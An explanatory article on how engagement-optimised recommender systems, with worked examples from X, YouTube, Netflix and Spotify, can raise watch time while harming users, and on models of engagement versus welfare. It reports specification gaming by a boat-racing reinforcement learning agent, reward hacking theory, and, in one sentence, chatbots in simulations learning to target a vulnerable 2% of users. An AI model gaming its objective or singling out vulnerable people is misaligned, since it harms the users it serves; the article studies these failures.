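# Recommender systems that harm users while succeeding on their own metric

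## How recommender systems choose content, and what it means to game their objective

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. These systems fill the YouTube homepage, the Netflix menu and the feeds of TikTok, Instagram and X, and they influence much of what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes to recommendations about 80% of the roughly 97 billion hours viewed on Netflix in the first half of 2026.

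The companies that run these systems cannot directly measure whether an hour of viewing did the viewer any good, so they measure engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. Engagement is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of the thing they want. It often rises and falls with user welfare (how good or bad the outcome is for the user, whether or not anything records it), because people tend to watch what they enjoy. When the two diverge, a system that maximises engagement may leave its users worse off while the company's figures improve. How often this happens on real platforms, and how badly it hurts people, is in dispute.

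### One recommendation, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so the feed makes a convenient example. X (2026) describes the feed's stages in the accompanying notes.

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidates. A large platform holds hundreds of millions of items, too many for any single ranking model to evaluate at every visit (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026), so a search that needs less computation first selects a smaller set. X takes recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers, which it finds with two neural networks. One turns the user's history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and the search keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from a blocked account.

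A larger model takes over at this point. For every remaining post it estimates the probability of each thing this particular user might do: like it, reply, repost it, click, follow the author. The list includes unwelcome responses too, such as tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, or reporting the post. The system combines the estimates in a weighted sum:

Score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + wₙ × P(actionₙ)

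Each P is a probability the model learned from data, and each w is a weight chosen by people at the company. Social Media Today, citing a reporter's analysis of the code X released in August 2026, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Marking a post "Not interested" has a weight of about −43, and reporting it has a weight of −234.

The table applies four of those weights to three imaginary posts. The probabilities are invented.

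| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.157 |
| A stranger's inflammatory political claim | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.331 |
| A stranger's explanation of a tax rule | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.057 |

The political claim scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.12 − 43 × 0.004 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.331. It ranks first almost entirely because of the replies it is likely to draw, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. If the chance of a report rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, the score would fall to −0.02 and the claim would rank last. The formula can therefore demote content that users dislike, but only if they register the dislike by pressing a button that counts against the post. If a user spends the evening in a bitter argument under the post and regrets it afterwards,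 the replies still count in the post's favour.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk through the same code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not running counts of likes and reports. People who saw the August figures missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large for a small predicted probability to affect the ranking.

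According to the same walk-through, X then adjusts the summed scores. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts so that no one fills the feed. In the example, the political claim drops to 0.248 but still ranks first. The system starts with a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35, keeping 15 spare in case a late safety check removes some.

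The system then logs how the user responds. It bases its next predictions on this history, and engineers use the same log to train the next model. YouTube works in a similar way. Its 2016 engineering paper, cited by Gamba and colleagues, describes a two-stage neural network trained on what people watched. This loop has side effects even when nobody is harmed. Popular titles generate far more data than obscure ones, so a model trained on that data tends to recommend popular titles. Aridor and colleagues include this bias in their account of Netflix.

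Both the model and the weights change often, and someone has to decide that each change is an improvement. Mick, an X user who follows each release of the code, records five values for "not interested" since August, from −43.2 to −55.72, in the December 2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

### How an experiment decides which version ships

The usual instrument for that decision is the A/B test: a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users, judged by chosen metrics. The company assigns users at random to the old version or the new one, waits, and compares the averages:

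Effect = average metric under the new version − average metric under the old version

Because users were assigned a version at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version. If the metric has risen and no other metric the company tracks has fallen, the new version normally replaces the old one.

Netflix ran a test of this kind from February to April 2025. Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees, report on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days. One group kept the first day's version of the recommender. The other received every update Netflix released during the period, each of which it had also tested individually. The updates raised total viewing and made users rely more on recommendations. They also moved viewing away from the biggest hits, mostly towards moderately popular titles.

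The study treats more viewing as a sign of better service, on the reasoning that people play a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior in this way a revealed preference. But the study's own model leaves room for doubt. In the model, a title has a true utility U for the user, and recommending it adds a bonus b at the moment of choice. The user plays the title when U + b is greater than zero and greater than the alternatives, so a recommendation can get a title played even if its U is slightly below zero. The user still gains if b represents the trouble of searching that they were spared, which is the study's interpretation, but loses if b represents a nudge they would rather have done without, and the viewing figures are the same in both cases.

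An A/B test therefore provides strong evidence, but only about the metric. It also doesn't always favour the worse content. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a YouTube engineer reports that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube had already replaced one failed metric. Until 2012, its search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. But people decide whether to click based on the title and thumbnail, before they have watched the video. In the engineer's example, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on another video and finds the same thing. The metric counted both clicks as successes, even though neither video showed the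 highlights.

In a 2012 post, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube conceded that its old approach had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than keeping viewers engaged, and that this had led to thumbnails showing cleavage. In March of that year, it began favouring suggestions that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. It made the same change to search in the autumn, after experiments that it summed up as "less clicking, more watching".

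Changing the metric from clicks to expected viewing time can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of viewers click a video with a misleading thumbnail and leave after 20 seconds, while 4% click a video with an accurate thumbnail and stay for eight minutes. The first video ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by expected viewing time, because it averages about 19 seconds per showing and the first averages 2.

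The engineer writes that views, the company's old measure, immediately fell by 20%. A news item from the time, Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, reported that the average viewing time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. Softpedia also reported that overall time on the site had fallen, but YouTube, which had the data, wrote that time spent watching rose immediately.

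Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in the literature for why YouTube did this, and consider them compatible. The first is that a finished video is better evidence of satisfaction than a click, and the second is that longer sessions make more money because they hold more advertisements. YouTube gave both reasons in its post. It treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and told creators that more watching meant more revenue. It also aimed to grow from 4 billion hours of viewing a month towards the several hours a day that households spent watching television.

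Watch time fixed the problem that had prompted the change, but it didn't distinguish viewing that people valued from viewing they didn't. The engineer writes that not all watch time is equal, and admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube later added user surveys, which it uses to estimate what it calls "valued watchtime".

### Gaming an objective

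Artificial intelligence researchers call what happened to clicks specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016), in which Amodei and Clark described training a program to play CoastRunners, a video game where the player is meant to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race. The program was a reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions and repeats those that bring reward. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over, and it never finished the course. Net Literacy's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2020), a summary of the work, reports that the program scored 20% higher than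 human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to the targets, which act as small rewards on the way to the real goal. Such rewards are safe if they are "potential-based", meaning that each one equals the change in some measure of progress from one position to the next. In the simplest case, a boat that circles back to its starting point would then get no net reward, but the CoastRunners targets rewarded it on every lap.

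*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, defines a proxy as hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. When all possible policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random with set probabilities, any two rewards that rank the policies differently are hackable, unless one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. The result guarantees that such a change exists, but not that a given algorithm, with its actual content and users, will find it.

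Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Public argument about recommender systems often runs together three different things under the word "gaming".

An algorithm can score well on its objective without doing what its designers intended. In one boat-racing game, an agent trained to maximise its score learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Likewise, a recommender trained on watch time could come to favour whatever keeps a sleepless person watching at three in the morning, because similar recommendations led to long watch times in its logged data.

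Creators can exploit the algorithm, as some did with misleading thumbnails before 2012. After the change, some creators shortened their videos while others padded them, each group guessing at what the new ranking would reward. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, on the formula that Twitter released in 2023, warned that publishing such details can help people game the ranking. X has begun to respond with labels, added in November 2026, for posts that fish for replies. According to Mick, a labelled post is supposed to get no credit for the replies it is likely to draw. That rule would cut the score of the political claim in the table from 0.331 to −0.269, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that the rule's last switch was on.

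A company can choose an objective knowing what effects it will have. YouTube's managers kept watch time as the objective even after views fell by a fifth, because they preferred what it measured. Gamba and colleagues call the choice of a ranking metric a political choice embedded in a loss function, the formula whose value a model is trained to minimise. If a company learned that its metric was hurting people and kept it for the revenue, the continuing harm would result from that decision rather than a software fault.

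One bad recommendation can involve all three. The clickbait of 2011 needed a creator to make the thumbnail, a ranking that promoted it and a company that had chosen clicks as its metric. Engineers can fix the objective, and labels or penalties can discourage creators, but neither will help much if the company is content with the result.

"Gaming" does not imply that the software intends anything. The software steering the boat had no concept of a race, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case as "Unintentional". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats specification gaming as one kind of misalignment, and describes misaligned systems as working exactly as programmed but not doing what people wanted. A recommender may therefore harm someone even if its code has no bugs.

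The definition depends on whose purpose the objective was meant to serve. YouTube's stated aim is to help people find videos that they want to watch and that give them value. A feed that holds an unhappy viewer for hours fails by that standard but succeeds if the purpose is advertising income. What a company wanted and knew therefore helps determine whether a harmful feed is the result of a mistake in specifying the objective or the product working as its owners wished.

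### Kinds of evidence

Researchers, regulators and litigants have used several methods to trace how optimizing a metric harms users. Each method covers a different part of that process, and none covers all of it.

- With a mathematical model, a researcher can prove that maximising engagement lowers welfare under stated assumptions about how people choose. Whether real people fit the assumptions is a separate question.
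- In a simulation, a learning algorithm faces artificial users. The experimenter can see whether it discovers a harmful strategy without anyone programming one in, but the users' weaknesses are the ones the experimenter gave them.
- Randomised experiments on real users can establish cause and effect on a live platform. They cover only the outcomes someone measured, usually over weeks or months.
- Surveys reach what logs omit, such as regret, or the wish to have seen something else. The answers are stated preferences, what people say they want when asked, and these have errors of their own.
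- In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the system recommends to them. They learn what a platform serves to an account that behaves in a certain way. They do not learn how many people behave like that, or what the content does to them.
- Company documents and court records can reveal what managers knew and chose, and what happened to particular people. Lawyers select such material to win cases, so it is a poor guide to how common the harm is.

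## Why a watch-time score cannot tell an absorbed viewer from an incapacitated one

Ranking videos by watch time made clickbait less profitable. But a click requires someone to be there, while watch time keeps adding up after the viewer has stopped watching.

Suppose a platform tests two clips and credits each with everything that plays in the session, much as YouTube began to do in 2012. Viewers watch clip A for 4 minutes on average and enjoy all of it. Clip B holds 97% of viewers for 3 minutes, which they also enjoy, but it incapacitates the other 3%. These people collapse at the start, and autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, runs for 60 minutes because they can't stop it. Clip B therefore scores higher, with an average of about 4.7 minutes per viewer. The example is extreme and constructed, and no documented case matches it.

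Clip A: 4.00 minutes

Clip B: 0.97 × 3 + 0.03 × 60 = 2.91 + 1.80 = 4.71 minutes

Clip B wins the A/B test by about 18%. Real recommender teams work for far smaller gains. Aridor and colleagues estimate that about two months of work on Netflix's algorithm raised the number of days on which subscribers played something by 0.21%. For comparison, they estimate that going back to the standard algorithm of ten years ago would cause a 4% drop.

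We can compare welfare by counting each enjoyed minute as +1, each idle minute as 0 and each incapacitation as −500. Clip A's welfare is then 4 per viewer, and Clip B's is 2.91 − 0.03 × 500, or about −12.

The −500 represents the 500 enjoyable minutes a person would give up to avoid one collapse, and that figure is open to dispute. Clip B is worse whatever figure is used, because its viewers enjoy only 2.91 minutes on average even if a collapse counts as zero. Its total value falls below zero once a collapse counts as a loss of more than 97 enjoyable minutes.

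### How personalisation finds the 3%

The example gets worse for the people at risk once the recommender ranks the clips separately for each user.

Suppose the platform first shows clip B to a random sample of users to collect data. A few of them collapse, and the log records 60 minutes for each. When engineers retrain the model on that log, its predictions for these users and for people with similar histories move towards 60. On their next visit, the model predicts 60 minutes for clip B and 4 for clip A, so it ranks clip B first. For everyone else, it predicts 3 minutes for clip B and 4 for clip A, so it ranks clip A first.

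| What the platform shows | Average minutes | Viewers incapacitated | Welfare per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A to everyone | 4.00 | none | 4.00 |
| Clip B to everyone | 4.71 | 3% | −12.09 |
| Clip B to the 3%, clip A to the rest | 5.68 | 3% | −11.12 |

Personalisation raises average viewing to 42% above the level with clip A alone. It also hides the problem, because the 97% who now see only a pleasant clip probably include most of the platform's staff and most of the journalists who write about it.

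The model does this without planning. It doesn't represent why some sessions last an hour or account for anything beyond the next session. It predicts a number for each clip and ranks the clips by that number. Its accuracy depends on how well past behaviour and other data reveal who is at risk. The at-risk group can be small. In simulations, chatbots have learned to single out a vulnerable 2% of their users.

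### Seizures and sleeping viewers

Parts of the example have happened. In December 1997 a prime-time episode of the cartoon *Pocket Monsters* (*Pokémon*) sent 685 children in Japan to hospital. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) identifies the trigger as large areas of red and blue that alternated 12 times a second. An official inquiry concluded that more than 10% of viewers had reported symptoms such as headache and dizziness. More people sought medical help that evening after news programmes showed the clip again. The episode did well by the usual measure of television success, with the highest ratings in its time slot.

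People with photosensitive epilepsy can have seizures when they see flashing lights or certain patterns. Jordan and Vanderheiden give the usual estimate of 1 person in 4,000, and note that doctors rarely screen for the condition, so an unknown number of people have it but have never had a seizure. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* states that 76% of the 1997 cases were first seizures. Those children's medical files and viewing histories could not have shown an earlier one.

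A recommender with access to age and sex could still predict photosensitivity slightly better than chance, because the condition is most common between the ages of 8 and 25 and 1.5 to 2 times as common in females as in males. The harmful images can also hold a person's attention before the harm occurs. *Reflex Epilepsy*, a medical review (Hanif and Musick, 2021), reports that 10% of patients with television-induced seizures are compulsively "drawn like a magnet" to the screen before a convulsion.

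The broadcast differs from the example because no algorithm selected it and a child's seizure did not lengthen the programme. It also reached everyone at the same moment, so hospitals saw hundreds of cases in one evening and reporters quickly connected them. A personalised feed that showed the same four seconds to the same children would spread the seizures over weeks, and each family would probably think its case was isolated. Even in broadcasting, regulators have depended on people to complain. Jordan and Vanderheiden found 30 programmes or advertisements that breached the UK's flashing rules between 2005 and 2021, and viewers had made 80% of the complaints that started those cases.

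Sleep is a much more common reason for video to play to somebody who isn't watching. Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) used the viewing records that Netflix supplies to its customers, and found that switching autoplay off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day. Six of the 76 participants mentioned that they used Netflix to relax and fall asleep. The researchers acknowledge that the viewing records don't show whether someone was watching, had left the room or was asleep.

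Advertisers have measured a related problem. WPP Media's *Uniting the advertising industry to create new standards in streaming viewability* reports a study of hundreds of millions of advertisements streamed to 20 million smart televisions in the first half of 2021. Between 8% and 10% played while the television was off. The figure was 17% for streaming sticks, dongles and games consoles, because these devices can keep streaming after someone switches off the screen. This almost never happened with apps built into the television. The sample covered only one manufacturer's televisions and only advertising bought through automated systems, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

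### Identical logs give identical scores

Video that plays in an empty room is wasted, but a person may want it playing while they sleep. According to an internal Spotify document that Bloomberg obtained in 2023, people listened to white-noise podcasts, such as recordings of rain or static, for 3 million hours a day. Futurism described the episodes as "seemingly aimed at listeners who are asleep". Many of those listeners presumably slept better because of them.

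Three people can therefore leave the same record.

| Viewer | What the log records | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed in a film | 60 minutes, no buttons pressed | +60 |
| Asleep, with no harm done | 60 minutes, no buttons pressed | 0 |
| Incapacitated | 60 minutes, no buttons pressed | −500 |

The platform records a log L of each session and computes a score S = f(L) from it, for some formula f. Two sessions with the same log get the same score, whatever f is. Engineers could change the weights, train on ten times as much data or use a larger neural network, and the scores would still be equal, because the platform did not record the information that distinguishes the sessions.

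X's penalties for "not interested" and for reports don't help identify an incapacitated viewer, because a person who has collapsed doesn't press either button or answer a survey about how they liked the video. Their condition also differs from a lapse of self-control. Economists who divide a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self assume that one of the two is choosing, but a person who has collapsed isn't choosing at all.

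Ignoring viewers who are asleep, let q be the share of silent hour-long sessions in which the viewer is incapacitated. The average value of such a session is then 60 × (1 − q) − 500 × q. If q is 1%, the average is 54.4, so the sessions do more good than harm overall. The average falls to zero when q is about 11%. The platform cannot work out q from these logs, but it could estimate q by finding out some other way what happened to a sample of the viewers.

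### Rare harm, slow harm and missing people

Clip B's mean viewing time of 4.71 minutes combines most viewers, who watch for 3 minutes, with a few who are incapacitated on the floor for 60. A company that compared medians would keep clip A, because clip B's median is 3 minutes. But a median ignores how long the longest sessions last, so a company that wants more total viewing hours has reason to use the mean.

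The harm is harder to find with more realistic numbers. Suppose clip B incapacitates only 1 viewer in 4,000, the usual estimate for photosensitive epilepsy. It would then score lower than clip A, because it outscores a 4-minute clip only if it incapacitates more than about 1 viewer in 57. But it would score about 0.5% higher than a harmless clip that people also watch for 3 minutes, while welfare per viewer would be about 4% lower.

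The platform would need a much larger test to catch the problem through complaints than to detect the extra watch time. Suppose 1 victim in 20 complains and the platform already receives one complaint per 1,000 viewers for various reasons. The victims would then raise the total by 1.25%. If a difference must exceed two standard errors to count as real, a test would need about 51 million people in each group to detect the extra complaints. Detecting the extra watch time would take only about 370,000 per group, assuming that ordinary viewing times have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. These rates are invented, but the imbalance is typical of rare harm because each victim adds 57 minutes of watch time and usually no complaint.

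Slow harm goes undetected for a different reason. A two-week experiment cannot record a breakdown that happens in the fourth month. By then the company has usually given the winning version to everyone, including the control group, so it can no longer make the comparison that might have revealed the cause.

Average watch time among active users also misses people who leave. Suppose 1,000 people watch clip B, and the 30 who collapse never come back. The next day, the average for active users is 3 minutes, and it doesn't include those 30. Analysts can avoid this by keeping everyone originally assigned to a group in the calculation and counting missing users as zero. Even then, a death, a cancelled subscription and a switch to a rival app all produce the same zero. A survey sent a month later reaches only the people who still open the app.

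The incapacitated viewers who stay in the data also distort it. If 1,000 people watch clip B, the log contains 4,710 minutes, of which 1,800 come from the 30 who were incapacitated. If a model weights each viewing by its length, 38% of the weight for clip B would come from the 3% of viewers who were not watching, and the model would treat their minutes as a strong preference for the clip.

Viewers who fall asleep can have a similar effect on a small scale. In iDownloadBlog's *YouTube's sleep timer has encouraged me to get to bed*, a blogger who dozes off in front of YouTube writes that he has to delete the night's videos from his history by hand so they don't spoil his recommendations. This is one man's impression, but the mechanism is general. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines how a recommender learned from behaviour that a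 platform's own bedtime reminders had produced.

### Harm that ends use and harm that prolongs it

So far clip B has brought in 60 minutes once. The platform's long-run gain or loss depends on what the injured viewer does next. The table counts the total minutes one susceptible viewer watches. With clip A, the viewer watches 4 minutes a day. After clip B, the viewer either never returns or returns every day for another hour.

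| Length of the test | Clip A | Clip B, viewer never returns | Clip B, viewer returns daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 14 days | 56 | 60 | 840 |
| 30 days | 120 | 60 | 1,800 |
| 365 days | 1,460 | 60 | 21,900 |

When the harm drives people away, the metric eventually shows a loss. After day 15 the platform has lost more viewing than it gained, so a month-long test will favour clip A for these viewers, provided the analyst counts those who left. A two-week test ends just too early to show this. Seizures would mostly be this kind of harm, since a person who knows what caused one will try to avoid it. The lost viewing gives the company a commercial motive to fix the problem, even if it never learns the cause.

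When the harm keeps people watching, a longer test strengthens the evidence for the harmful clip, because clip B gains another 56 minutes on clip A each day the injury continues. A hidden seizure every evening is hardly plausible, but poor sleep and social withdrawal are more realistic examples. People who sleep badly may watch more at night and sleep worse as a result, and people who have withdrawn from friends have more time to watch.

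Some harm keeps people watching for a while before they quit. If the viewer watches for an hour a day and quits the platform after 120 days, they have already contributed 7,200 minutes. At 4 minutes a day, clip A would need almost five years to match that. Companies often answer criticism of short-term engagement by pointing to long-term measures, such as whether users are still active months later. Because those measures only protect people from content that makes them leave, they don't address harm that keeps people watching.

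### Whether richer logs would help

The argument from identical logs applies fully only when the logs are identical, and platforms record much more than minutes watched. Fortune (2019) quoted YouTube as saying that since 2016 its recommendations had focused on satisfaction, measured by viewer surveys, shares, likes, dislikes and other signals. Researchers have also tried to correct watch time itself. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) warns that long videos collect more minutes because they are long, and that people spend time on videos they don't like. To identify real interest, the researchers also looked for a like, a follow, a comment, a share or a visit to the creator's profile.

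An incapacitated viewer does none of those things, so a system that required one of them would give clip B no credit for the lost hour. It would also give no credit to a film that a contented viewer watched without touching the screen. That may be acceptable, but both viewers would still produce the same score.

Other data could separate absorbed viewers from incapacitated ones. A phone's motion sensor records whether anyone has moved the phone, and a television can report that its screen is off. An analyst should also be suspicious of a clip that people watch for either 3 minutes or 60, with nothing in between, although a recording of rain might show the same pattern because some people sample it and others fall asleep to it.

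A simple rule can also help, up to a point. Suppose the player stops after 30 minutes and displays a prompt to check whether anyone is still watching. Clip B's average falls to 3.81 minutes, below clip A's 4, so the platform no longer ranks it higher for the whole audience. But for the 3% at risk, the personalised system still compares 30 minutes with 4 and shows them clip B.

Counting idle minutes as zero protects the 3% who collapse in this example. Clip B then gets no credit for a collapse, and clip A scores higher for every viewer. This removes the reward for harming people but doesn't add a penalty. If the other 97% liked clip B enough to watch it for 5 minutes, its average would be 4.85 minutes even without idle time. A platform that chose one clip for its whole audience would pick clip B again, lowering welfare by about 10 points per viewer.

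### Whether a model that understands the video would help

A language model that can process images might recognise clip B as dangerous before anyone collapsed. Today's models can describe what happens in a video, and a company could have one examine every upload. The effect depends on where the company uses the model's output.

If engineers add descriptions of clips to a system that predicts watch time, they may increase the harm. If a clip's description includes violent flashing, and a user once left a flashing clip running for an hour, the system can predict another hour more accurately. The ranking still puts the clip with the highest predicted watch time first.

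The alternative is to use the model as a gate, which rejects unsafe videos whatever their score. *SafeScreen* (Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan, 2026) describes one for people who need special care, such as those with dementia. It defines safety relative to the viewer. For example, a film about hospitals may comfort a former nurse but frighten a child who has just had surgery. The system takes three to five candidate videos from YouTube, and a language model uses the viewer's profile to write five or six questions about each, such as whether it contains sudden loud noises. Other software searches the video for answers, and the language model rejects any video that fails. The viewer gets the first one that passes. In tests with 30 artificial patient profiles and 90 requests, the system's choices differed from YouTube's ranking in 80% to 93% of cases.

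This change of objective matters more than the choice of model. The design would still have trouble with the 1997 cartoon. It examines one frame every two seconds, and colours that alternate 12 times a second go through 24 full cycles in that time, so every sampled frame would show the same colour. More frequent sampling could fix this. A harder problem is that the gate relies on a profile of the person's sensitivities, and most of the children who had seizures in 1997 would have had nothing to list.

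### A signal and a reason to act on it

Platforms already know that people fall asleep in front of their videos. YouTube began testing a sleep timer in August 2024, at first for paying subscribers (Tubefilter, *If long-form YouTube videos are your bedtime ritual, a new "sleep timer*, 2024). Viewers set it by opening a menu and choosing how long the video should run before it pauses (Google, *Set a sleep timer*). The timer helps people who expect to fall asleep and remember to set it, but not someone who collapses without warning.

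Advertisers reacted differently to the televisions that were off, because they were paying for the wasted minutes. WPP Media, which buys advertising for other companies, had already pressed streaming services to ask viewers whether they were still there. When that only partly worked, it joined the measurement company iSpot in comparing the services' counts with data from the televisions, which gave an independent record of whether the screen was on. Disney, Paramount and other media companies then agreed to work on common standards.

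Profit can also give a platform a reason to reduce listening, as it did with white noise on Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify could ban white noise podcasts to boost annual profit*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, says that Spotify's algorithm had accidentally promoted these recordings because the company wanted to push spoken podcasts. When Spotify noticed, it considered removing them from that part of the service and steering listeners elsewhere, which it estimated would add $38 million a year to profit. A spokesperson later said that the plan had not gone ahead. Taylor (2023), in *Spotify has had enough of people 'gaming the system' to make money*, reported that in November 2023 the company moved to reduce what creators could earn from noise recordings. Spotify could detect this listening, but its reported reason for acting on it was profit, and listeners who slept well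 to the sound of rain might have been worse off.

The incentives are even weaker for clip B. The injured viewer is not a paying advertiser and may not know what happened. Even if the platform logged a reliable signal of incapacity, a system that maximises minutes would use it only to predict minutes better. Someone at the company has to decide that the signal should count against the clip and accept a lower average watch time.

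### Flash detection as a check from outside the metric

Flashing images are one case where people did decide that. After the seizures of the 1990s, broadcasters and regulators in Britain and Japan wrote limits based on what is in the picture, and international bodies followed. Jordan and Vanderheiden explain that a sequence counts as hazardous only if it flashes more than about three times a second, the flashes involve a large enough change in brightness or a saturated red, and they fill enough of the screen. A study they cite estimated that British limits published in 2001 left at risk only 0.1% of the people who would respond to the strongest flicker. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* associates the broadcasting rules with a fall in television seizures in Japan, although this doesn't establish that the rules caused all of it.

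Software can apply such limits before anyone watches. Apple's *Video Flashing Reduction* (2023) describes a detector that never uses data about viewers' behaviour. For each frame it computes the average brightness and compares it with the level to which the eye has adapted:

Contrast = brightness of the frame ÷ adapted brightness − 1

It then filters the sequence of contrasts for the flicker rates that cause discomfort, adds up their energy E over a short interval, and converts the result into a risk between 0 and 100:

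Risk = 100 × (1 − e^(−((E − 33) ÷ 200)³)) when E is above 33, and 0 otherwise

An energy of 100 gives a risk of about 4, and an energy of 333 gives about 97. If the user has switched the feature on, the device dims the dangerous frames and lowers their contrast. The risk score does not depend on how long people watch a clip.

Apple's software works in real time, so it may let the first few flashes through before it reacts. It also measures only brightness, so it should respond less strongly to red and blue of similar brightness, which is close to what hurt the children in 1997. TikTok screens uploads and lets people skip the videos it flags. When TikTok introduced that option, Hale reported in *TikTok Users Can Now Auto-Skip Videos That Might Trigger Photosensitive Epilepsy* that users apparently couldn't turn it on until they had come across such a video. That first video may cause a seizure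 in someone who doesn't know they are photosensitive, and looking away is too slow to prevent it. Jordan and Vanderheiden calculate that a viewer may have seen nine frames of a fast video before they can react.

Flash detection works because doctors know what kind of flashing causes seizures and engineers can measure it in the frames. Nobody has a comparable formula for detecting that a video will deepen a particular person's despair or keep them from sleeping. The same video may not harm another viewer, and the damage may come from watching a hundred videos in a row that would each pass inspection alone.

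## Mathematical models of engagement and user welfare

Someone who watches a hundred videos in a row could have stopped after any of them. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of why people choose to continue with something they would rather leave. Each model makes assumptions about what people want, how they choose and what the platform can observe. The models in this section treat people's tastes as fixed. Other models let the content change what people want, and researchers have studied those mostly by simulation.

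### A deliberate self and an impulsive self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will move it out of reach. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it in both cases, and a feed optimized only for engagement can make the same mistake.

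Their model splits the user into a deliberate self, whose interests count as the user's real interests, and an impulsive self. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app. After each item the impulsive self reacts first, and if the item appealed to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. Three quantities describe the content:

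- Value (v) is the average benefit of an item while the deliberate self still wants to watch. Every item also costs W, the worth of whatever else the user could have done with the time.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

A session has two phases. At first the user benefits from watching. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. Then the deliberate self has had enough, but the user keeps watching for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. Adding the two phases gives:

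Expected engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the deliberate self foresees this and doesn't open the app, so engagement and utility are both zero. In the table, v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and only the moreishness varies.

| Moreishness | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
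| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement peaks at p = 10/11, where the user watches 15 items and gains zero utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement always peaks at zero utility when the platform can change only moreishness. If p rises slightly further, the user quits "cold turkey", and engagement drops to zero after having tripled.

The company in this model tries to maximise users' utility, but it can observe only their behaviour. Suppose that a change to the ranking lengthens the average session from 5 items to 9. If the change raises moreishness from 0 to 0.8, utility falls from 10 to 6. If it instead raises span from 0.8 to 8/9 and leaves moreishness at 0, utility rises from 10 to 18. The company can't tell from the average session length which of these happened.

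The model also assumes that the deliberate self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth and can always stay away. The app can therefore waste nearly all of its benefit, but it cannot leave the user worse off than having no app. These assumptions are least plausible for the users of most concern, such as those who underestimate how long they will stay or who open the app against their own wishes. Kleinberg and colleagues note that moreishness is not the same as addiction. Economists' models of addictive substances also describe how past use changes the body and, as a result, the person's later enjoyment.

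### When engagement is a good guide

In this model, engagement is a good guide to welfare if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value per item. Sessions then grow longer mainly because people still want to watch. To state this exactly, suppose that moreishness never exceeds a, and that value always lies within b of some typical level v₀. A platform that picks the most engaging content instead of the best content then costs the user at most:

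2b × (items watched with the best content) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

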